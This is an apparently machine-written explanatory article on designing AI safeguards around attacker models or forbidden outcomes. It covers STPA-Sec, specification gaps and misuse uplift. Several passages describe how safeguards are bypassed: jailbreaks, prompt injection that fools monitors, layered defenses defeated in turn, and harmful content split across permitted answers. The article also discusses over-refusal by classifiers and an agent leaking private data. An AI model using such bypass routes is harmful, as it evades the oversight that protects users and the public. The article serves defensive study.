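# Modeling the Adversary or the Forbidden Outcome in AI Safety Design

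## The two things a safeguard can be built to recognize

In AI safety, a safeguard is anything a developer adds to an AI system to keep it from causing harm. It can be a short program that screens requests, a second AI model that reads the first one's output, or training that teaches the model itself to refuse some requests. Most work on safeguards concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone can type anything into these chatbots, and a few users want help committing crimes.

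A safeguard can react to signs of an attack, such as wording that people have used before to trick a model, or an account with a record of abuse. It can also react to a harmful result, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, regardless of the conversation that led to it. Real systems mix the two approaches. The first fails when an attack is one that nobody had thought of when the safeguard was designed, and the second when nobody specified the harm in advance.

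### The path of a request

A request starts as text that a user types. The application usually puts standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it and may add relevant documents or web pages. The model reads all of this as one run of text and writes an answer piece by piece. With a chatbot, the process ends when the answer reaches the screen. With an AI agent, which is a model that can operate other software, the answer may be a command. A program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text, so a single request can repeat this loop many times.

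Developers can place a check almost anywhere in an AI system or its training. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, lists the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and the outputs. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defenses into six stages, from cleaning the training data to screening the finished answer together with the request. Checks on the input and the output come up constantly. An input filter checks a request before the model answers. An output classifier is a separate model that judges the answer, usually while the main model is still writing it.

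Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has checks on both requests and outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a potentially harmful cybersecurity task or when the model starts to carry one out. The user then gets a notice, and a less capable model answers instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a longer series of safeguards for the company's Astra model: trained refusals, then classifiers around the model, then a search for abuse afterward. Other monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop an agent mid-task.

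### What the check looks for

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the attacker is normally the user. A prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which someone else hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the weaknesses these attacks exploit to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, which lets an attacker put instructions in the data.

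An adversary model describes the techniques, resources, identity or intent of the attackers that designers build a safeguard to recognize. NIST's taxonomy, for example, describes attackers by their goals, by what they control (the training data, the queries, the documents a model reads, or the model's own parameters), and by how much they know about the system. An adversary model can also describe who someone is. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

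An outcome model describes the harmful result a safeguard is meant to prevent, however that result comes about. It can be a list of hazard categories or a longer document. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but prohibit help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

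An input filter can look for either attacks or harm, though people often assume that only output classifiers look for harm. Meta has published input filters of both kinds. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has an adversary model: Meta trained it on a large corpus of known attacks, and it labels each piece of text "benign" or "malicious". It is not meant to catch a plainly worded request for something dangerous, because such a request contains no trick. *Llama-Guard-3-1B* can also filter inputs, but it sorts text by 13 categories of hazard, including violent and non-violent crimes, and applies the same categories to requests and answers. OpenAI likewise uses one monitor and one content policy to check both the inputs to its image generator and the finished images.

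The remaining combination, an output check that looks for attacks, is less common on its own, but some designs include it. Anthropic's newer system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request that led to it. The company says this makes jailbreak attempts easier to spot.

Researchers are familiar with the contrast between the two models. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents its method, which acts on a model's internal activity, as an alternative to countering specific attacks. Modeling the adversary is still attractive, however. NIST observes that the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same across different models and kinds of misuse, so one can catalogue them without specifying the misuse. A bank, a hospital and a games company could then use the same technique detector without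 agreeing on what counts as harm.

### New attacks, missing harms and harmless users

Two tests follow from the way these designs fail, and any safeguard can face both.

The first is the novel attack, a kind of attack that the designers had no examples of when they built the safeguard. *DoubtProbe* (2026) criticizes detectors trained on curated attack data because they do well on attacks that resemble their training examples but may lag behind new patterns. An adaptive attack is harder to defend against, because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the particular safeguard. Developers look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a safeguard fail. Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries at a prompt injection succeeded about half the time, based on developers' reported results for models released up to mid-2025.

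The matching test for outcome models is the specification gap, a harmful result that the written definition omits or describes wrongly. In a fuller account of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists what they should and should not stop. The definition includes ransomware, spyware and sabotage of water or power systems, but excludes theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic made these exclusions knowingly and has other classifiers for some of the excluded topics, so they are not necessarily gaps in the whole system. The attacker's skill matters little here, since a clumsy request for an excluded harm gets past these classifiers as easily as a clever one. The worrying gaps are the harms that appear on neither side of such a list because nobody thought of them.

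A safeguard can also fail by blocking harmless requests or answers. These are called false positives, and each design produces a different kind. A technique detector is likely to stop a teacher who pastes a famous jailbreak into a chat to ask why it works. An outcome checker is likely to stop a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is fatal. Even a small rate can mean many refusals. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use, or 500 in every million.

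False positives are worst in dual-use subjects, where the same information or action can serve harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It later rewrote its definition of what to block, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and in its tests the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

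Better wording cannot solve every such case. Breaking into a computer network on a client's orders and breaking into it to steal may involve identical steps. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. Those are facts about the person, which an outcome model does not include. The designer must therefore either block everyone, as Anthropic chose to do with Fable 5 for the time being, or add some of the adversary model to tell users apart.

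### An invented example

Invented numbers make the two kinds of failure easy to compare. Suppose that 1,000 attacks reach a system, 900 using techniques that the designers have listed and 100 using others. A technique detector catches 98% of the first group and 5% of the second, either by luck or because those attacks resemble listed ones. It stops 882 + 5 = 887 attacks and misses 113.

Now suppose an outcome checker replaces it. The designers' definition covers the harm that 950 of the attackers want but not what the other 50 want. The checker catches 96% of the harms in its definition and none outside it, so it stops 912 attackers and misses 88.

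On these figures there is little to choose between them. Then the attackers adapt.

| What the 1,000 attackers do | Missed by the technique detector | Missed by the outcome checker |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 113 | 88 |
| All use unlisted techniques | 950 | 88 |
| All seek results outside the definition | 113 | 1,000 |

Each design misses many more attacks under one kind of change and is unaffected by the other. If *q* is the share of attackers who use unlisted techniques, the technique detector misses 20 + 930*q* attacks in 1,000. If *p* is the share who want something outside the definition, the outcome checker misses 40 + 960*p*. (With *q* at 0.1 and *p* at 0.05, these give the 113 and the 88.) The two formulas are nearly the same, and when *q* and *p* are both 1, the outcome checker misses slightly more. The arithmetic doesn't favor defining the harm over listing the attacks, so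 any reason to prefer one has to come from how easily attackers can change *q* and *p*.

The outcome checker's 88 in the middle row of the table is too favorable. It holds only if the checker recognizes a harmful answer equally well whatever technique produced it. Real classifiers learn from examples, and an unusual technique can yield an answer that looks unlike any of them. When Anthropic replaced separate checks on requests and answers with one check on the pair, successful jailbreaks in human red-teaming fell by more than half. The separate checks had been missing a good deal of harm that could be detected by checking the request and answer together.

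### What it costs an attacker to switch

Attackers can easily change *q*, because someone who wants working malware does not care which wording produced it. If the same techniques tend to work across many kinds of misuse, as NIST observes, then one person who finds an unlisted technique and posts it online raises *q* for everybody. The extreme case is the universal jailbreak, which works on most or all harmful requests in a domain.

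Moving *p* is harder, because a different result helps attackers only if it is still worth having. The malware author can get an answer by asking for a history of computer viruses instead, but has no use for it. Each attacker has to find an acceptable substitute, and one attacker's substitute may be worthless to another.

Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The bypass was real, but by Anthropic's account it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, because the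 US government had imposed export controls on the model over the report. The reasoning is still sound, and Anthropic has since used it in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which gives the lowest grade to a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools.

The asymmetry depends on how good the definition is. If a definition names one dangerous pathogen and omits another that is just as deadly, an attacker can switch with almost no effort, and *p* becomes as easy to move as *q*. The definition has to cover the results that attackers would accept, which is much harder than covering the ones they have asked for so far.

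Switching to a different jailbreak can also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics, Anthropic saw a model's score drop from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaks. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options, so an attacker using the most damaging of these jailbreaks gets a model that will answer but is only slightly more accurate than chance. The size of the drop varied between jailbreaks, though, and Anthropic thinks attackers can probably find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

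The best argument for keeping a technique detector is that many attackers never adapt. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the documentation for an earlier version of its filter, reports that less motivated attackers mostly use common tricks that are easy to detect. It adds that an attack must now beat both the filter and the model behind it. In the invented example, if both detectors ran together and their misses were independent, about 10 attacks in 1,000 would get past both (0.113 × 0.088 is roughly 0.01). Assuming independence is optimistic once an attacker knows which safeguards are in place. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers of safeguards.

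## Choosing where the analysis starts, with threats or with losses

Before building a detector, designers have to decide whether to start by listing the ways people might attack the system or the outcomes its owners cannot accept. This choice is much older than chatbots. Computer security developed in response to hostile people, and safety engineering in response to accidents in places such as aircraft and power plants. Both fields provide evidence of what each starting point misses.

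### Three ways to spot an intruder

An intrusion detection system watches a computer or a network for signs of a break-in. *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) divides these systems into three families.

Misuse detection compares activity with signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. It relies entirely on a model of the adversary, and it detects known attacks accurately but is ineffective against new ones.

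Anomaly detection relies on a profile of normal activity instead of a description of attacks. Designers record the system during a period without attacks and use machine learning to build the profile from the recording. The detector then flags whatever departs from the profile. It can catch a novel attack, but it may also flag an accountant who works late for the first time, since harmless behavior is often new too. Designers must also choose which features of the activity to measure. Sekar and colleagues point out that experts tend to choose these with known attacks in mind, so the detector still depends partly on a model of the adversary.

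In specification-based detection, people write down what a program or network may legitimately do, and the detector flags violations. Rare but harmless behavior raises no alarm as long as the specification permits it. A detailed specification takes a long time to write, but a looser one lets more attacks through.

*On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring* (Sekar, Bowen and Segal, 1999) includes a rule that shows the appeal of starting with losses. Unix machines used to run a program that answered other computers' questions about a machine's users. A flaw in it let attackers run their own programs with full control of the machine. The program normally needs to start only one particular program, so the rule shuts it down if it tries to start any other. Because the rule is not based on the flaw, it would work just as well against a flaw nobody had found, as long as the attacker's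 aim was to start another program.

A specification of permitted behavior is close to an outcome model, but it blocks any behavior it doesn't list. An omission therefore causes a false positive instead of a missed harm. False positives are easier to discover, because the people whose work stops will complain. But somebody has to be able to write the list. That is feasible for a program with one job, but nobody could list every legitimate answer a general chatbot might give.

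### Adding statistics to a specification

The three families trade off catching novel attacks against avoiding false alarms. In a method published in 2002, Sekar and colleagues tried to avoid this tradeoff by combining two of the families. They wrote simplified specifications for two basic Internet protocols as state machines, which list the stages an exchange can pass through and the events that move it from one stage to the next. For example, when a packet of data reaches the gateway between an organization's network and the Internet, either the packet is for the gateway itself, or the gateway passes it to a machine inside, or nothing happens until a timer runs out.

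All of these events are legitimate, so a specification alone would raise no alarm. The detector therefore counts how often each one occurs, over periods from a thousandth of a second to about 17 minutes, and compares the counts with those from training. Someone scanning a network for machines doesn't know which addresses are in use, so many of their packets go to unused addresses and the number of timeouts jumps. The detector can flag this jump without being given a description of a scan.

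The team tested the method on recorded traffic from a 1999 evaluation run by Lincoln Labs. It detected all 43 attacks in scope, spanning 11 types, and averaged 5.5 false alarms a day. That rate was at the low end for the evaluation, even compared with systems that used signatures.

The result covers only attacks that were "in scope." The team modeled only the lower layers of network traffic and excluded several single-packet attacks because the method depends on repetition. It also acknowledged doubts about how realistic the test data was. The result is good evidence that a detector can catch attacks its designers never described, if those attacks disturb something the designers chose to count.

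### The argument for losses

William Young and Nancy Leveson, two engineers at MIT, wanted security to borrow from safety engineering earlier, while designers are still working out what to protect. Their paper *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013) introduced a method called STPA-Sec. It focuses on what allowed the system to enter a state that a threat could exploit, rather than on the threat as the cause of a loss.

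Safety engineers deal with accidental losses, and security engineers with deliberate ones. But a release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant is the same loss whether or not anyone intended it, and investigators may never establish intent. An organization can also list the losses it cannot accept on one page, while threats are numerous and keep changing. A defense built for the most sophisticated attacker can still fail against a clumsy one that nobody considered.

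Another reason to start with losses is that designers can change their own system but can do little about the attacker. If they remove a weakness, they stop every threat that depends on it, including threats they have never heard of. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. Designers still need to know something about the attacker, though, since how thick a wall should be depends on what the enemy can throw at it.

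### The steps of STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method that engineers use for aircraft, cars and railways. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarizes Leveson's idea that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

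The analysts start by listing losses, which are harms that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. They then list hazards, which STPA-Sec calls vulnerabilities. These are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Each hazard gives a constraint that forbids it. If the hazard is that an agent sends private data to outsiders, the constraint is that the agent must not do so.

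Next comes the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. The controllers in it can be people, teams, ordinary programs or AI models. The analysts take each order, or control action, and ask whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways:

- nobody gives it when the situation requires it
- someone gives it when it is wrong or harmful
- it comes too early, too late or out of order
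- it goes on too long or stops too soon.

The analysts then write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action might happen. This is where they first consider attackers, as deliberate causes alongside bugs, misunderstandings and missing information.

Each entry traces back to a shorter, earlier list, which helps a reviewer see what is missing. The method's proponents accept that nobody can prove such a list complete, because no mathematical model describes a whole system and everything it will do.

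### Applying the steps to a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, issues refunds through a payment tool and passes difficult cases to staff. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) find losses by asking what each affected party values and then inverting the answer. The shop values its money, so paying refunds it does not owe is a loss. Customers value getting the refunds they are owed, so failing to receive one is another. They also value privacy, so revealing one customer's order to someone else is a third.

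The hazard to the shop's money is a state in which the agent can send a payment that no order justifies. The control structure runs from the managers who write the refund policy, through the agent, to the payment tool, and warehouse records and payment confirmations flow back. Asking the four questions about the single action "issue a refund" already identifies a fair number of ways it can go wrong.

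| Question about the refund | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The order qualifies and the agent refuses or forgets |
| Given when wrong | The order does not qualify, the amount is too high, or the money goes to the wrong account |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the warehouse confirms the return, or after staff have already paid |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps retrying after a payment has gone through, or stops halfway through an order with several items |

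The shop could refund the full price of an order twice for several reasons. The agent could try again after a lost confirmation, the agent and a member of staff could both handle the complaint, or a customer could hide an instruction in a message. Capping total refunds at the price of the order stops the second payment in all of these cases, and the designers can write the cap without having to think of the causes.

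The cap doesn't stop a customer who falsely reports that a parcel never came and asks for a refund of exactly what it cost. That refund looks the same as an honest one. To tell them apart, the shop needs either information about the parcel or an adversary model that covers the customer.

Doshi and colleagues give an example in which a calendar agent causes harm without an attacker. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. An attack detector would miss this because there is no attack, but an analysis that starts from the user's privacy leads to a requirement that such emails leave out private reasons.

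The team then turned its requirements into formal rules and checked them on a mathematical model of the agent's tools. Without the rules, the checking program quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data, but with them it found none up to a fixed length. The team had not yet tried the rules on a working agent. It also considered only agents with one narrow task, arguing that a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely.

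### Trying the method on frontier AI

Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a scenario from other researchers, in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research and gives it access to confidential code without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. The loss under study was the unauthorized loss of the company's intellectual property. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and traced four of them to possible causes.

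Many of the causes lay outside the model and its monitors. Commercial pressure, such as a manager's deadline, could delay a shutdown, and security staff might lack the authority to insist on one. A catalogue of attack techniques would probably not include that kind of pressure. A technical safeguard could fail unnoticed because no one checked that it had worked. Designers could also overestimate how well a human reviewer resists persuasion.

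This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. Mylius set the results against an outline of a safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive, so STPA could be expected to add to it. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and did not have the details of any company's real system. The hazards also came from an existing threat model, so the exercise is only partly an example of starting with losses.

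The usual objection to a method this thorough is that it takes too much work. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that the company could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known of them from the start. The pilot took little work, though the judgment about what it could have prevented was made in hindsight.

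Language models can do some of the hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at going through a checklist of unsafe control actions. But they also add hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and finds that the tool might email a report with errors still unresolved, and that someone could tamper with the description of a system to steer the analysis.

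### The argument for attackers

No organization can give equal protection to everything it might lose. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and describes hostile threats by their capability, intent and choice of targets. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Getting Started with Threat-Informed Defense* argues that defenders who understand how adversaries behave can decide which measures to pay for first.

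Some losses matter only if someone is both able and willing to cause them. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* starts by supposing a world with two million cybercriminals and two billion Internet users, or 1,000 users for every criminal. Most people's accounts are therefore safe, however poor their defenses, because nobody targets them. A criminal who wants money also needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its average cost, including the cost of finding someone worth attacking.

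Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to profit. The criminal must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among everyone else (0.05 ÷ 0.0001). Such traits are rare. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open a bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A list of losses would include all of those bank accounts without showing that the weakness hardly matters.

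*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* makes clear that this reasoning covers only attackers who want money. Someone who wants a nerve agent does not need to break even over many attempts. The reasoning also depends on the price of labor. Paying people to research strangers one by one is expensive, and a language model can do it for much less, so a ranking of threats by cost to the attacker may not stay correct for long.

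Another objection is that a list of valuable things does not show which weak point an attacker will use. Shostack (2014), in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, gives the example of a retail bank whose money moves in one central ledger. Almost every system in the bank has some access to that ledger, from the website to the programs that calculate tax. An analyst who starts from the ledger and traces these connections ends up modeling all the bank's software, which takes more work than modeling it directly. Shostack recommends that developers start with the software they know and use the list of assets later to rank the problems they find. This is an argument against starting from a list of losses alone, but not an argument for starting with attackers.

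### How far starting with losses can answer

STPA-Sec addresses Shostack's objection well because it goes beyond a list. Its control structure models how software and people work together, and the analysts examine every command in it. They would eventually reach the bank's tax programs, but they would have to draw a very large diagram.

The method handles deliberate attacks less well. Yu and colleagues collected researchers' criticisms that it gives little guidance on intentional scenarios and can overlook confidentiality. A diagram of orders and feedback may omit the route by which data leaks. Yu's version maps the flow of data instead, and on a car's Bluetooth key it identified more information-related problems than the original did. An MIT thesis, *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* (2019), started with losses but added a threat-first tool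 at the end. It used attack trees, which branch from an attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it, to give the scenario step the structure it had lacked.

A loss-first analysis can rank losses by how bad they are, but it needs outside help to rank them by how likely anyone is to try to cause them. Mylius recommends concentrating on any hazard that threat modeling has already identified as especially worrying. Threat-first practice also draws on loss analysis. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026) is a manual for describing threats, but the first step in developing a profile is to identify what the organization does and what impacts it could suffer, and threat scenarios are the second step.

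The two schools therefore differ less in practice than in their arguments. Both start with losses, then consider attackers to rank those losses and fill in the scenarios. This order seems right because a safeguard against a loss, such as the cap on refunds, can stop even a threat the designers overlooked, though they have no such protection against a loss they overlooked.

Whom they ask therefore matters. Mylius's demonstration lists six losses, including stolen research, fines and a damaged reputation, and all six fall on the AI company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might consider other parties and gives national security as an example. A team that consulted only its employer would leave the public out of its definition of harm, and the later steps would be unlikely to correct the omission because they all work from the list of losses.

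## Writing down the forbidden outcome and finding the gaps in the definition

A list of losses is too general for a classifier to apply. For example, "Do not help anyone shut down a hospital" doesn't settle whether a chatbot should explain how ransomware spreads when a nurse, a student or the hospital's own IT department asks. Someone has to turn the losses into rules about particular requests and answers, and many specification gaps arise in that step.

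In July 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed set of such rules, for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

### Four categories of use

The rules sort cybersecurity work by how dangerous it is likely to be.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power, water or medical devices; hiding from security software; smuggling out stolen data; attacks on the Internet's backbone | Block everything |
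| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking in with permission, to test defenses); writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw; security tests of industrial, telecom and financial systems; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; research in public sources; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
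| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analyzing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works; teaching | Allow |

Anthropic also lists topics that these classifiers are not meant to cover. The list includes cheating in video games, solving captchas and scraping websites, as well as the scams and cryptocurrency thefts mentioned earlier.

Anthropic accepts that every security capability has some defensive use, and that defenders regularly practice a few of the prohibited activities, such as getting past security software. It prohibits these activities anyway because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do, and because they often appear in real attacks.

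That reasoning makes this outcome model partly a model of the adversary. Ransomware on a hospital's computers is close to a loss in itself, but hiding from antivirus software is only a step toward one. Anthropic put that step on its list partly because criminals often take it, which is a fact about adversaries. The classifier treats a program that evades antivirus software as a forbidden result, however the user came to ask for it, while for the hospital it is one technique among many. Any definition written in terms of a model's answers will probably depend in part on knowledge of adversaries. It will then share a weakness of adversary models, because a criminal who finds a new route to the same loss may want help that isn't on the list.

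### The safety margin

A classifier estimates which category a request belongs to, and sometimes it is wrong. Developers can choose which kind of error it makes more often by setting how likely harm must be before it blocks a request. A request with a 10% chance of being harmful will get through if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 5%.

For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to allow only very clearly safe requests. The company uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. This margin is much larger than in any earlier release, and it includes a good part of the low-risk category and some benign work.

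The Ukrainian news report *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) collected users' complaints from the first three days. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, objected that Fable refused anything indirectly connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to get a weaker model. Anthropic's rules, published a few weeks later, list secure coding as benign, so Suiche's case was a false positive by that standard.

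The margin protects against misjudgments by the classifier. If the classifier slightly underrates a request that is close to a banned activity, the margin will probably still stop it. The margin doesn't help with mistakes in the definition, because an activity that its writers never thought of isn't banned and so has no margin around it.

### A harm that nobody listed

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, formalize this problem by defining *H* as the set of all harmful intents. A safety specification is an attempt to turn *H* into a list of rules that a program can check. Nobody can know all of *H* in advance, so every specification is incomplete. They add that good scores on a benchmark, including their own, probably overstate real safety, since attackers can be more inventive than benchmark writers.

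The experiments included two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which classify text as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. Neither had a category for an agent that obeys a prompt injection. Hazard lists mostly describe things a user might ask for, but in a prompt injection the user has asked for nothing wrong.

A definition can also mention a harm but describe it badly. Pramod and colleagues built 2,828 conversations in which an AI agent came across a planted instruction. In about two-thirds of them the agent carried it out, and in the rest it refused and finished the user's task. One monitor read each conversation and judged whether the tasks in it added up to something harmful. Its AUC, the probability that it rated a random harmful case above a random harmless one, was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The monitor was apparently reacting to the planted text, which appeared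 in both groups. When the team had the same model judge only what the agent did, the AUC rose to 0.985.

This is a fairly clean comparison between recognizing an attack and recognizing a harmful result, because the model and the conversations were the same. Most of the improvement came from a better description of the harm. The main limitation is that a single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's side of every conversation from the planted instruction onward and simulated the agent's tools.

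Deliberate exclusions can also become gaps. Anthropic doesn't specify which of its out-of-scope topics other classifiers cover and which it considers harmless. If a company's fraud and cybersecurity teams each excluded cryptocurrency wallet hacking because they thought it belonged to the other team, neither classifier would stop the theft, even though both teams would think their lists of covered topics were complete.

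### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Anthropic points out, in explaining its biology classifiers, that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Someone building a weapon would grow the same pathogen. In cybersecurity, nearly everything in the high-risk category likewise has both legitimate and harmful uses.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests the extreme case, in which harmful and harmless sessions produce transcripts that no statistic can tell apart. Monitors were right between 49.6% and 50.3% of the time, whether the sessions lasted two turns or 64. If two groups produce the same transcripts with the same frequencies, a monitor that reads only transcripts can do no better than guess, however capable it is.

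Whether to block everyone in such a case depends on what share of them mean harm and how the damage compares with the benefit. Suppose a share *p* of the people asking mean harm, answering one of them does damage *D*, and answering anyone else does good *B*. Blocking is the better policy when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one person in 10,000 is malicious, the damage has to be more than about 10,000 times the benefit. That is plausible for a pandemic virus but probably not for a scan of public websites. Because *p* describes the people asking, even a ban defined purely by outcomes depends on an estimate about adversaries.

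*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that current policies have the balance wrong, because defenders can't predict attacks at scale unless they build agents that carry them out. The paper proposes confining those agents to audited test environments and using their findings to train other agents that can only defend. This would change who may use a dangerous capability but keep the definition of one the same. Anthropic's position is closer to this than it first appears, because it intends to block high-risk work only until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

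### A boundary that depends on other people's tools

Anthropic classifies finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the same flaw, and low-risk if they can. It reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about flaws, so a block is justified only where Fable 5 would give attackers something new. The same answer can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

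Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it just before then, the bypass would have been serious, because presumably no other tool could find it. Getting a model to do the same thing today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define the quantity involved. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, misuse uplift is

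Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*)

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks that attackers complete with the help of a protected, capable model, and *r*_weak is the share that a weaker, unprotected model completes by itself. Suppose the two shares are 60% and 10%. The uplift is 50 percentage points. If someone then releases a free model that completes 55%, the uplift drops to 5 points, although nothing about the protected model has changed.

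Uplift is difficult to measure because the test tasks must be too hard for the weak model, doable for the strong one, and harmful enough that a model with safeguards refuses them. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset, which makes it nearly useless for testing safeguards. When they generated 4,800 questions of their own and filtered them for all three properties, about 1% passed, leaving 50 in biology.

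The baseline also tends to rise, not fall. Zhuo and colleagues observe that developers have no effective way to update the safeguards on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once such a model can find a certain type of flaw, that ability stays available.

Under a rule like Anthropic's, each developer's boundary also comes to depend on its least careful competitor. If one company releases a model that finds difficult flaws for anyone who asks, every company with such a rule may permit the same. This may be the right decision for each of them, since a block would mostly inconvenience defenders, but none of them has decided whether the capability should be available at all.

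### Harm spread over several answers

Isaac Asimov described a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being. Several robots each perform an act that seems innocent to them, but together the acts poison someone. Brown and colleagues describe a recent case in which people used language models at every stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Writing a cover letter or a practice interview answer is harmless in itself, so no single request has to break a rule.

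#### What the proofs establish

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues formalize this mathematically in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They call the set of permitted texts *P* and define a censor as a function that returns any text in *P* unchanged and replaces any other text with one from *P*, such as a refusal. They reach three results.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behavior is acceptable, unless the definition of "acceptable" includes every program or none. So no censor can recognize all malware from its code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A useful classifier also doesn't have to be right about every possible program.

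Another result concerns censors that see only the model's answer. If the model can disguise its answers in any reversible way, and the user may know how to undo the disguise, every permitted answer might be a forbidden one in disguise. A censor that must never let forbidden content through therefore has to permit everything or nothing. This result is about guarantees and doesn't show how often a real censor would fail. The team says it also doesn't cover censors that read the request along with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

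The result about combinations is harder to avoid. A forbidden text *w* can be written as *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where *S* is the structure that joins the pieces *e*₁ to *e*ₙ. Every piece can belong to *P* even when *w* does not, so a censor that checks one text at a time can enforce *P* without error and still fail to prevent the harm. In principle, two different permitted answers, repeated in the right order, are enough to convey any forbidden text, though at one bit per answer a page of 2,000 characters would take about 16,000 requests.

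Glukhov and colleagues note that the user has to know *S* already. This limits the danger if the hard part of a harmful project is knowing how the steps fit together, since permitted pieces then won't help a beginner much. But the pieces will help a great deal if the hard part is a single step that looks like ordinary science.

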